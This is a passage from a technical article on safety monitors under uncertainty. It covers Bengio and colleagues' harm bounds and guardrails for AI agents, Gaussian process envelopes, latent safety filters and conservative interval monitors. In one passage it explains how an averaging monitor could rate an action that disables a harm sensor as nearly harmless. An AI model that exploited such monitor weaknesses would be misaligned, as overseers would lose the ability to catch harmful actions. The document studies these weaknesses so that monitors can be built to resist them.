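So $W$ never grows on average. In the example with five theories, the true one starts with a probability of 0.2, so $W$ starts at 5. For the probability to fall below 0.01, $W$ would have to exceed 100. The chance of that at any given moment is at most 5 percent, because a higher chance would push the average of $W$ above 5. Ville's inequality (1939) extends this limit to the whole run, however long it lasts.

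If the true theory has prior probability $P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta P^*$. The sum in the rule for the plausible set is at most 1, so any cutoff $\alpha < \delta P^*$ then keeps the true theory in the set. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk of every action at every step is no higher than the maximum risk over the set. With five equally likely theories and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the cutoff must be below 0.01.

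Bengio and colleagues also give two simpler rules. If the readings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the monitor can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and risk. With enough data, that theory's risk will be at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. After ten visits to the bay, this rule gives a risk of 0.2 even if the true risk is 0.4. The other rule doesn't require independence. It divides the highest product by $\delta P^*$, which gives 5.3 in the example. That is useless as a bound on risk because no probability exceeds 1.

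### What the guarantee assumes

The true theory must be on the list and have a prior probability above zero. The loading bay's Beta posterior does not meet this condition, because it is continuous and gives zero probability to any exact value. Engineers would have to round the possible risks to a finite list, as in the example, and hope that one entry is close enough to the truth.

If the true model is not among the candidates, the maximum can be far too low. Suppose the real risk in an area is 0.5, but the engineers allow only 0.1 and 0.9. Whenever the robot's clean visits outnumber its failures by three, the odds in favour of 0.1 are 729 to 1. A cutoff of 0.01 then removes 0.9, and the monitor reports a risk of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues prove that in such a case the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other.

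Engineers must also know how small the prior probability of the true theory might be, because the cutoff must be below a fraction of it. Bengio's results in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume "a sufficiently broad prior". But the more theories a prior covers, the less probability it can give to each, and the lower the cutoff must be. If engineers allowed just two equally likely behaviours for each of the 1,170 states in the small landing model, the cutoff for a 5 percent error rate would start with more than 350 zeros after the decimal point. With a cutoff that low, some very pessimistic theory would stay in the set after almost any amount of data.

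The proof also assumes an exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large model. According to the paper, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. However, the guarantee does not require independent observations, which matters because a monitored system's own actions affect what it observes next.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a small problem in which they could calculate the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list marks which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists as equally likely.

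The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at the average reward they expected from the best arm. An arm whose average reward equals the limit explodes on half of its pulls. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, and the agent favours arms with high predicted rewards. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the monitor rejects every arm.

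The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each monitor at several alarm thresholds. They compared the plausible-set rule at different cutoffs, the rule for independent readings, the posterior average, and a "cheating" monitor that was given the hidden list.

Even the cheating monitor had frequent explosions at a threshold of 0.1, although it almost eliminated them at low thresholds. A 10 percent risk on each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, the threshold for each step must be about 0.4 percent. The posterior average prevented all explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones, usually with less reward than the cheating monitor.

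The plausible-set rule's behaviour depended mostly on the cutoff. With a cutoff near 1, the set contained little more than the most probable theory, so the monitor rejected few arms and explosions were common. Rejecting fewer arms increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the explosions came so early that the reward began to fall. With a cutoff near 0, the monitor rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. The rule for independent readings was similarly conservative. Intermediate cutoffs gave results close to those of the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

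The guarantee applies only at the end of this range where the monitor refuses almost everything. With 1,024 equally likely theories and an error rate of 5 percent, the cutoff must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at any cutoff above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. Once the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability, a rival stays in the set until it is about 20,000 times less probable. If two theories differ by one unit on an arm's average reward, it takes about 20 pulls of that arm to make one about 20,000 times less probable than the other, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps.

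In practice, the maximum was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, even at large cutoffs. But this was because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, large cutoffs usually gave an estimate that was too low. A monitor can therefore be cautious on most actions and still underestimate the risk of the dangerous ones.

The experiment also favoured the average because the researchers drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The posterior probabilities were therefore exactly right, so the test had none of the errors that taking a maximum is meant to protect against.

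### Average or upper bound

If costs simply add up, the average is the right number for deciding whether to stop. Suppose a violation in the loading bay costs €1,000 and a detour costs €300. The expected cost of entering is

$$\sum_m \Pr(m \mid \text{data})\, R_m \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000\,\bar R$$

where $R_m$ is the risk under model $m$ and $\bar R$ is the posterior average. The spread of the posterior drops out of the calculation. The robot should take the detour if $\bar R$ is above 0.3, and since it is 0.17, it should enter. In 1,000 bays with the same record, entering would cost about €167,000 in total, while a monitor that compared the 95 percent quantile with the same threshold would spend €300,000 on detours.

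The relative harm of accidents and delays already determines the threshold, so the fact that accidents are far worse, which supporters of upper bounds often point out, is not by itself an argument against the average. If a violation were 100 times as bad as a detour, the threshold would be 0.01, and the average would trigger an alarm in both the bay and the corridor. An engineer who lowers the threshold because accidents are worse, and then uses a quantile for the same reason, has counted that reason twice.

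The better argument for an upper bound is that the posterior probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the committee member that estimates 90 percent should have a weight of 30 percent instead of 5. The correct average would be 28 percent, but the monitor would compute 5 percent and stay below its 10 percent threshold. The maximum is 90 percent with either weight. It requires only that the right theory has enough weight to stay in the set, whereas the average requires every weight to be roughly right. The average is hardest to defend in rarely visited states, where the weights come mostly from the prior.

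Ordinary data can't correct some errors in the weights. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which harm means that someone gets hurt with one in which harm means that a sensor records someone getting hurt. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same readings, so their relative weights don't change. But their predictions differ for an action that would disable the sensor. If the prior gave the first theory only 5 percent of the weight, an average would treat disabling the sensor as nearly harmless. A low enough cutoff keeps both theories in the set, and the monitor can then use the highest harm estimate in the set to reject the action before it ever happens.

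The drawback is that a single pessimistic theory can block an action for a long time. In the committee example, if the weights are right, 19 out of 20 such alarms will concern an action with a risk of 1 percent. The first open problem on Bengio's list is how to avoid underestimating the risk without sometimes overestimating it massively. One suggestion in the 2024 paper is to let a human mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

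Bengio's later work has moved towards the average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. It would check every action that an AI agent proposes, and block or replace those above a harm threshold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give this guardrail an exact rule. The predictor estimates the probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, if the system releases an answer ($q_1$) and if it withholds it ($q_0$). The system withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds,

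$$\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0},$$

reaches a set threshold. This rule responds mainly to relative increases when harm is rare. A rise from 1 to 5 percent scores 1.65, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.005 percent scores almost the same, while a rise from 40 to 60 percent scores only 0.81.

The rule doesn't require a search for a cautious theory at each decision, which the 2024 paper had listed as an unsolved problem. The 2026 paper still recommends some caution, with a margin for approximation errors and a preference for withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. The 2024 bound limits the true risk, provided the true theory had some prior weight. The 2026 argument instead measures safety against the posterior, and is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm. The theorems do not establish whether the posterior itself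 reflects a hazard.

LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover harm from honest, isolated mistakes caused by a lack of data, the kind a monitor is most likely to make in a rarely visited state.

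## Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A monitor can turn uncertainty into a risk estimate by using an average, a quantile or a worst case. Where data are very scarce, that estimate depends mostly on the prior, so some engineers skip the estimate. Their monitors may instead require every plausible outcome to be safe, or reject any input the model is too uncertain about.

### Gaussian process safety envelopes

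A Gaussian process envelope is the range $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean, $\sigma$ is the posterior standard deviation and $\beta$ is a multiplier the engineers choose. The monitor requires the whole range to be safe. In the braking example, it would permit a speed only if both ends of the envelope were within 15 cm of the robot's path. An unfamiliar speed has a large $\sigma$, so it can fail this test even if the predicted drift is zero.

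*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) combined envelopes with a Lyapunov function, $V$, which measures how far a system is from its target state. If $V$ falls at every step, the system can't leave the region around the target in which it started. The method therefore requires $V$ to fall for every outcome in the envelope.

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, use this kind of test to control the water levels in three connected tanks. An ordinary controller proposes valve settings $u$ for the current levels $x$. An approximate linear model, $Ax+Bu$, predicts how the levels will change, and a Gaussian process predicts that model's error. The proposed settings must satisfy

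$$\nabla V(x)^{\top}\big(Ax+Bu+\mu(x)\big) + \beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla V(x)\| + \lambda V(x) \le 0$$

The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, the second adds the worst error inside the envelope, and the third sets a minimum rate of decrease. If the proposed settings fail the test, the controller applies the closest ones that pass.

For example, in a single tank with $V = x^2$, a level 4 cm above its target and $\lambda = 0.02$ per second, the level must fall by at least 0.04 cm per second. If the Gaussian process predicts an extra inflow of 0.01 cm per second with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the controller allows a margin of 2.8 standard deviations, the valve must be able to lower the level by about 0.11 cm per second to cover the worst case within that margin. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the required rate rises to 0.33 cm per second. If the valve can lower the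 level by only 0.3 cm per second, no setting meets the condition. The controller still applies a setting chosen to keep the shortfall small, but the safety guarantee doesn't cover that step.

In simulation, one tank's level fell to 44.8 percent without the safety check, just below the permitted minimum of 45 percent. With the check, Tonini and colleagues saw no violations. On a simpler system, the average standard deviation fell by 70 percent over twelve rounds of data collection, and the region that the method certified as safe grew by 28 percent. They saw no violations on this system either, but in the first three rounds the model's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 37 percent of the time. The envelope was about 30 percent wider than those intervals, which was probably not enough to make up for such a large error. The lack of violations in those rounds is therefore weak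 evidence that the envelope is reliable.

This test checks one step ahead. Jagdt and colleagues instead calculate the set of states the system might reach at each of several steps, and require the last set to lie in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe. Tonini and colleagues avoid long horizons because the accumulated uncertainty can make the controller too cautious, but their guarantee therefore applies to each step separately and does not limit the total risk of a long run.

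### Choosing the multiple

For an envelope that must hold at every input at once, the multiple is the $\beta$ from the earlier error bound. This $\beta$ depends on the norm limit $B$, the data and the required confidence. For the robot's drift, with $B = 1$ and measurement noise of 1 cm, $\beta$ is again 4.3 after one test. It rises to only 5.2 after 1,000 tests at the same speed, because repeated tests add little new information. After 100 tests at speeds so far apart that their results are unrelated, it would be 22.6.

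More data can therefore widen the envelope. At the first tested speed, the envelope would extend 4 cm to either side after one test and more than 22 cm after a hundred, although $B = 1$ already rules out any drift above 10 cm. This case is extreme, since real tests are usually run at speeds close enough for one result to help predict another. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning controllers safely, prevents such widening by keeping only the values that lie in every envelope so far.

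SafeOpt searches for the best controller setting while trying only settings that its envelope shows to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that its users usually replace the calculated multiple with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a simulated function with a norm of 10 to see how often it would try an unsafe setting.

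| Multiple | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The calculated multiples were meant to give 99 percent confidence, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. The exact rates would differ for other functions. Across 100 functions, the envelope with a multiple of 2 failed to contain the function in an average of 27 percent of datasets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. If the norm is set much too high, the envelope can become so wide that SafeOpt finds no new setting it is allowed to try.

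Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently cannot derive the norm from what they know about a machine. Sangeerth and colleagues found that their bounds held in all 200 repetitions of an experiment, but they had estimated the norm from the simulation model itself. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, but separately for different regions, so the algorithm can be less cautious where the function is smooth.

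Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose the robot drifts 3 cm in a test at 1 metre per second, the measurement error is at most 1 cm, and each additional metre per second can add at most 20 cm of drift. Every speed up to 1.55 metres per second is then safe, because the drift cannot exceed 15 cm. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe speed to try next, so an error in its intervals cannot cause an accident. Engineers can often justify a limit on the rate of change from physics, but the guarantee fails if the limit is wrong.

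### The uncertainty-aware latent safety filter

Nobody can write down a safe range of pixel values for a robot that works from camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, Conference on Robot Learning, 2025) presents a filter for such robots. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. A classifier recognises latent states that correspond to known failures, such as a collapsed tower.

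The world model can be badly wrong about actions it has never seen. In a simulated driving test, the training data never showed the car entering a certain dangerous region. The model predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a detector that examined only the predicted state would have found nothing unusual.

Seo and colleagues therefore train several extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and the proposed action. The disagreement among these networks, $u$, measures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers set a cutoff, $c$, using recorded runs held out of training. For each run, they find the value of $u$ that 95 percent of steps stay below, then choose $c$ so that about 95 percent of runs have a value no higher than $c$. (Both figures were 90 percent in the real-robot experiment.) This limits false alarms in familiar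 situations, but not the number of unfamiliar situations the filter misses.

The filter then gives each state a safety margin:

$$m(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(c-u)\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is negative for known failures and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Crossing the cutoff therefore counts as a failure, just like knocking over the tower. Reachability analysis finds the lowest margin the robot would encounter if it always chose the best available action from then on:

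$$V(z,u) = \min\{m(z,u),\; \max_a V(z',u')\}$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ are the next latent state and disagreement after action $a$. If a proposed action would lead to a state where $V$ is too low, the filter replaces it with the action that leads to the highest $V$. The robot can thus turn back before it reaches the cutoff. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot if even the replacement action has a disagreement above the cutoff.

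In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results for 1,000 random starting positions. An unfinished run is one that reached the time limit.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
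| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states, learned from successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The full filter halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The version that did not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness failed slightly less often than the robot with no filter, but completed fewer tasks.

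The gain in completed tasks depends on the controller that the filter supervises. With a controller trained to imitate safe demonstrations, the full filter reduced failures from 44 to 15 percent, but unfinished runs rose from 4 to 28 percent and successes rose only from 52 to 57 percent. The filter that avoided only known failures increased this controller's failure rate to 51 percent, probably because it chooses replacement actions with high predicted safety, and those predictions can be far too optimistic for unfamiliar actions. The cutoff therefore helps the filter choose a replacement action as well as decide when to intervene.

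The researchers also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8 percent with the full filter. Because every sequence was dangerous, this test does not measure how often the filter would interrupt safe play.

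A driving test in which the training data contained no failures shows how much depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 1% | 56% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 15% | 3% |

### Neural predictive monitoring

A monitor can also check for unreliable predictions. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*. They trained a neural network to predict from a system's current state whether the system could reach an unsafe state within a fixed time, and used a rejection rule to decide whether to trust each prediction.

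The rule compares the network's output with its outputs on calibration examples, for which the correct answer is known. Each example has a score equal to one minus the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Suppose the network gives a new state a 90 percent probability of being safe. The state's score would be 0.1 if "safe" is correct and 0.9 if "unsafe" is. If 3 percent of the calibration examples have a score of at least 0.1, the prediction's *credibility* is 0.03. If 0.1 percent have a score of at least 0.9, its *confidence* is one minus that share, or 0.999. The rule rejects a prediction if either number is below a threshold, which Bortolussi and colleagues learn from the network's mistakes on the calibration examples. Here the rule might reject the prediction for low credibility, because the network gave its answer a probability of only 90 percent and nearly always gives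 more than 99 percent.

The rule is meant for systems that switch to a safe fallback when a monitor predicts danger. A cautious system would also switch whenever the rule rejects a prediction.

The researchers tested the method on models of a neuron, an artificial pancreas, a helicopter, a set of water tanks and a cruise controller, with 10,000 test states each. The networks made about 208 errors in the 50,000 predictions, and the rule rejected all but two of these errors. It rejected between 3.5 and 9.9 percent of all predictions, depending on the system. After the researchers retrained the networks with more examples from the doubtful regions, the networks made about 49 errors, of which the rule missed one or two, and rejection rates fell to between 0.5 and 2.7 percent.

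Most rejections were still unnecessary. Only about one in 15 rejected predictions was wrong before retraining, and about one in 13 afterwards. This may be acceptable when so few predictions are rejected, but a system that stopped at every rejection would usually stop unnecessarily.

The test states came from the same distribution as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Bortolussi and colleagues describe credibility as a measure of how likely a state is to belong to that distribution, but the calculation uses only the network's output. An unfamiliar state can therefore receive high credibility if the network is wrongly confident about it.

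### When unfamiliar means dangerous

Intervening because a situation is unfamiliar makes sense only if such situations are dangerous often enough. In the loading bay, where a violation costs €1,000 and a detour costs €300, avoiding all unfamiliar places saves money only if more than 30 percent of them would cause a violation. Engineers can record how often unfamiliar places are dangerous as a group, even though they can't know the risk of each one in advance.

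How well unfamiliarity predicts danger depends on why the data are missing. In one driving test, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 expert runs that always steered away from an obstacle, and only 50 random runs. The data were missing mostly where the danger was, so unfamiliarity was a good warning sign. But a warehouse robot may have rarely entered a loading bay because there was little to collect there, and that would be poor evidence that the bay is dangerous.

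In the same driving test, a car that avoided the obstacle could leave the mapped area and enter places that were safe but absent from the training data. The cutoff would have penalised the car for this, so the researchers tracked its true position and switched off the penalty outside the mapped area. A robot that relies on its cameras could not do this without another way to know where it was and that the place was safe.

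When the researchers changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, the networks' disagreement stayed below the cutoff and the filter worked normally, but larger visual changes made the robot stop. Disagreement is better than a simple measure of visual novelty because it can stay low when a change doesn't affect the prediction.

A familiar state can also be dangerous. If the robot had failed on 400 of its 1,000 visits to the corridor, the 95 percent credible interval for the risk would be narrow, from 0.37 to 0.43, so a monitor that measured only uncertainty would let the robot in. The full latent filter has a separate classifier for known failures, which probably explains part of the difference between its 20 percent failure rate and the 28 percent rate of the version trained only on successful runs. That version also had half as many training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate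 the effect of the classifier.

Even the full filter can miss dangers in familiar situations. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong about situations similar to its training data, and that the filter does not account for randomness in outcomes. An action that usually works but occasionally topples the tower could pass both tests.

The cutoff is most useful when the training data contain few failures. The driving test with the obstacle measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly. With no random runs in the training data, the filter scored 84 percent with the cutoff and 50 percent without it, which is no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, it scored 97 percent either way.

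### What a binary cutoff loses

A cutoff on uncertainty does not distinguish evidence of safety from evidence of danger. With a uniform prior, the mean risk in a new area is 0.2 after three clean visits and 0.8 after three failures in three visits. The two posteriors have the same variance, so any cutoff on variance treats the areas alike. A monitor that estimates risk would rate the first area as safer, even if it raised an alarm in both.

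This matters most when every option is unfamiliar. If a robot on a blocked route can choose only between those two areas, a cutoff gives it no basis for choosing, and a filter with a halting rule would stop it where it is. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A cutoff also ignores how severe the harm could be, so it treats a possible scratch and a possible collision alike if the model is equally uncertain about them. A Gaussian process envelope keeps more of this information, because a state can pass despite wide uncertainty if its predicted outcome is far enough inside the safety limit.

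Replacing the cutoff with a gradual penalty may not help. Seo and colleagues trained a controller to maximise its task reward minus a penalty proportional to the networks' disagreement. It failed in 63 percent of runs on the block task. Adding the full filter reduced failures to 26 percent but left 33 percent of runs unfinished. The researchers conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety, but they report only one penalty strength. A large enough reward can outweigh such a penalty however likely an accident is, which cannot happen with an alarm threshold on a risk estimate.

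*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps a graded safety value. The method uses calibration data to measure how much a learned value function overestimates safety, and corrects for this when deciding whether to switch to a safe controller. An unfamiliar state then doesn't trigger the switch if its predicted safety margin is large enough, but the correction may be too small if the calibration data contain no similar states.

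## When a conservative estimate is not conservative

A monitor that acts on the upper end of an interval is cautious only if the true value is no higher than that end. For the interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues, this condition is called inclusion. Schnitzer and colleagues say that an interval model includes the true model if both have the same states and actions and every true transition probability lies inside its interval. Without inclusion, the proof that the monitor is cautious fails, and the width of the intervals does not show whether inclusion holds.

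### Intervals that narrow too fast

Linearly updating intervals do not ensure inclusion. Suppose a forklift driver gives way to the robot at a crossing exactly half the time. The engineers start with an interval of 0.01 to 0.99 and a strength of 5, and process all the visits in one batch. If the driver gives way on $k$ of five visits, the interval becomes

$$\frac{0.05+k}{10} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{4.95+k}{10}$$

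This interval contains 0.5 unless all five visits go the same way, which happens one time in 16. After 995 visits the denominators are 1,000, and the interval contains 0.5 only if $k$ is 496, 497, 498 or 499, each of which has a probability of about 2.5 percent.

| Visits | Width of interval | Typical sampling error | Interval contains 0.5 | Upper end below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 94% | 3% |
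| 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 74% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 38% | 31% |
| 995 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 10% | 45% |

The interval's width shrinks faster than the sampling error (here one standard deviation of the observed frequency), so the typical error in the last row is three times the width of the whole interval. With strengths of 5 and 10, the defaults of Suilen and colleagues, the interval contains the true value about 25 percent of the time after 995 visits. In this example, the interval is reliable mainly when there are few visits.

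When the upper end is too low in a well-visited state, the error is usually small. After 995 visits, the upper end is more than 0.03 too low only about one time in 50. It is also much less likely to be too low for rare events than for an event with a probability of one half. With an initial interval of almost 0 to 1, the upper end is the failure rate the engineers would get by adding five or ten extra visits that all ended in failure. If the true risk is 1 percent, the upper end is too low after 1,000 visits only if the robot never failed, which has a probability of about one in 23,000. This may partly explain why the interval monitor almost never underestimated the risk in most of Skurka and colleagues' tests.

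Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but both ends of an interval can approach the true value while the interval excludes it most of the time. Their rule for when to stop learning has a similar weakness, because it checks whether the highest and lowest permitted risks are close enough together, not whether the true risk lies between them.

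When choosing a robot's policy, Schnitzer and colleagues accept interval learners that do not guarantee their intervals include the true model, because these learners give tighter intervals from less data. To certify how well the policy performs, they build new intervals that include the true model with a stated confidence, which they set at 99.99 percent for each environment in their experiments.

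### Transitions missing from the model

Suilen and colleagues assume that the engineers' list of possible transitions is correct. Any transition not on the list has a probability of exactly zero, however few visits the state has had, so no interval covers it. Suppose the engineers list that a robot in the loading bay can leave, wait or hit a forklift, but forget that a loose floor plate can give way. If the plate gives way on 2 percent of visits, the model leaves out that danger whether its intervals are wide or have narrowed.

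Taking the list from the data instead of domain knowledge would not solve this, because an event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 visits.

When an unlisted transition occurs, the monitor may get a reading that is impossible under every permitted model. Such a reading reveals the error, and engineers can program the monitor to raise an alarm when it gets one. If the reading instead fits a listed transition, the monitor will attribute it to that transition and the error will stay hidden.

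Engineers could instead assume a minimum probability for every real transition. If that minimum is 1 percent, a real transition has less than a 1 percent chance of staying unseen in 459 visits to its starting state. Engineers could also add an outcome for "anything else" and count it as a violation. But even a small upper bound on that outcome's probability adds up over a long horizon. After 1,000 visits to each state without a surprise, it could still add almost 10 percentage points to the estimated risk over 35 steps.

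### Rare states merged with common ones

Whether a state is rare depends on how the engineers define the states. Suppose the robot has driven down an aisle 1,000 times. The floor was dry on 990 visits, with 50 failures, and oily on ten, with six failures. A model that records whether the floor is oily gives a 95 percent credible interval of 0.31 to 0.83 for the probability of failure on an oily floor, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 raises an alarm there. A model without that variable has a single state with 56 failures in 1,000 visits, and its interval is 0.04 to 0.07. This interval describes the average visit well but is far too low for an oily floor, and more data would only narrow it around the average.

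Merging states can cause errors over several steps even when the average is right. Suppose the true probability of a slip is 5 percent on a dry floor and 60 percent on an oily one, the floor is oily 1 percent of the time, and a violation requires two slips in a row. The merged model gives a risk of about 0.3 percent. But oil present at the first slip is usually still there for the second, so the true risk is about 0.6 percent.

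Skurka and colleagues tested this kind of simplification with "coarse" versions of their test systems, in which some of the system's variables were hidden from the learner. On the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor significantly underestimated the probability of reaching the final square for some sequences. As a result, it missed more cases than the ideal monitor at some thresholds. This happened on no other system. The interval monitor still underestimated the probability for fewer sequences than the frequency monitor did.

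The other coarse systems showed no significant underestimates, so merging does not always make the monitor unsafe. But the convergence proof does not apply to any of the coarse models, and a monitor's output does not show whether a simplification is harmful.

### An environment that changes

A correct interval can become wrong if the system changes after training. In the corridor, the linearly updating interval was 0.099 to 0.109 after 1,000 visits. Suppose a new floor coating raises the true risk to 0.5, and the robot then fails on 25 of its next 50 visits. The interval rises only to about 0.12 to 0.13. If the engineers had capped the strengths at 50 and 100, as Suilen and colleagues suggest for changing environments, it would rise to about 0.30, but it would still be less than 0.01 wide and still exclude the true risk. With only two outcomes, this version of the update rule can shift an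 interval when new data conflict with it but cannot widen it.

Intervals with a formal guarantee do no better when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding intervals out of their test of this case, reasoning that the guarantee would lose all meaning.

If engineers can anticipate the kinds of change, they can collect data from many versions of the environment. Schnitzer and colleagues did this for a simulated drone flying between obstacles in varying wind. They trained its policy on 300 sets of conditions and evaluated it on 300 others. They found, with 99 percent confidence, that the policy's risk of failure exceeds 29 percent in at most 2.7 percent of new conditions. The true share was about 0.3 percent, so the bound was cautious. But the bound applies only if the new conditions come from the same distribution as the 600 sampled ones, so it would not cover a floor coating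 nobody had thought of.

### Calibrated and conservative estimates

The true model is rarely available for comparison, so engineers often judge a monitor by how its estimates match what later happens. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, define two standards for this. Written in terms of risk, an estimate $\hat R$ is calibrated if

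$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \hat R = q) = q \quad\text{for every } q$$

and conservative if the probability on the left is at most $q$. Among all the moments when a calibrated monitor outputs 10 percent, a violation follows in 10 percent of cases. With a conservative monitor, a violation follows in 10 percent of them or fewer.

This requirement is weaker than Skurka and colleagues' requirement that a cautious monitor not underestimate the risk for any sequence of readings. A monitor that outputs 10 percent on every visit to the aisle is conservative in Cleaveland and colleagues' sense because the average risk is under 6 percent, but it greatly underestimates the risk on an oily floor, where the true risk is 60 percent.

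Their monitor does most of its work in advance. They divide the system's continuous states into small boxes and allow a transition between two boxes whenever any state in the first can reach any state in the second. This covers everything the system could do, and some things it couldn't. They then compute the highest risk for every box and store the results in a table. At run time, a state estimator gives a probability to each state, and the monitor averages the stored risks using those probabilities. They prove that the result is conservative under three assumptions:

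1. The risk in the table is at least as high as the true risk for every state and control action.
2. The state estimator is calibrated, so the system is in a given state 30 percent of the time when the estimator gives that state a probability of 30 percent.
3. Once the true state is known, the monitor's estimate provides no further information about whether a violation will occur.

Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove the first assumption. The boxes allow for more than the system can do, but the model of sensor errors comes from simulation data and describes average behaviour. It is often unclear which way to shift its probabilities to make it more cautious. The proof also seems to need a stronger second assumption, because it relies on the estimator's whole distribution being right, not just the probability of each state taken separately.

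The monitor's test case was a simulation of two water tanks that drain constantly and share one inlet. A violation occurs if a tank empties or overflows within ten steps. Computing the monitor's table for 51,005 starting conditions took about 24 hours on an 80-processor server. In 500 trials of up to 50 steps, 74 ended in a violation. The results table compares the monitor with one version that uses only the estimator's average state and another that knows the true state.

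| Monitor's input | Calibration error | Part of the error from optimistic estimates | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average state only | 1.57 points | 0.82 points | 0.828 |
| Full distribution over states | 0.25 points | 0.09 points | 0.867 |
| True state | 1.29 points | 0.46 points | 0.870 |

The calibration error is the average gap between estimated and observed risk, in percentage points, across ten bins of estimates, with each bin weighted by its share of the estimates. The ranking score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one.

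The monitor that used the full distribution was therefore very well calibrated on average, but because of the weighting, large errors in a seldom-used bin hardly affect that result. The monitor that used only the average state was conservative in every bin with at least 50 estimates, yet about half of its total error came from optimistic estimates. Those estimates were probably in the nearly empty bins, which Cleaveland and colleagues left out of their plot. All the trials also started with the tanks about half full, so they provide little evidence about unusual states.

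### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into an interval with a coverage guarantee, and needs neither a prior nor a correct model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
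2. Train the predictor on the training set.
3. Measure the size of its error on each calibration example.
4. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, find the error in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, when they are sorted from smallest to largest.
5. Extend the interval by that amount on each side of every new prediction.

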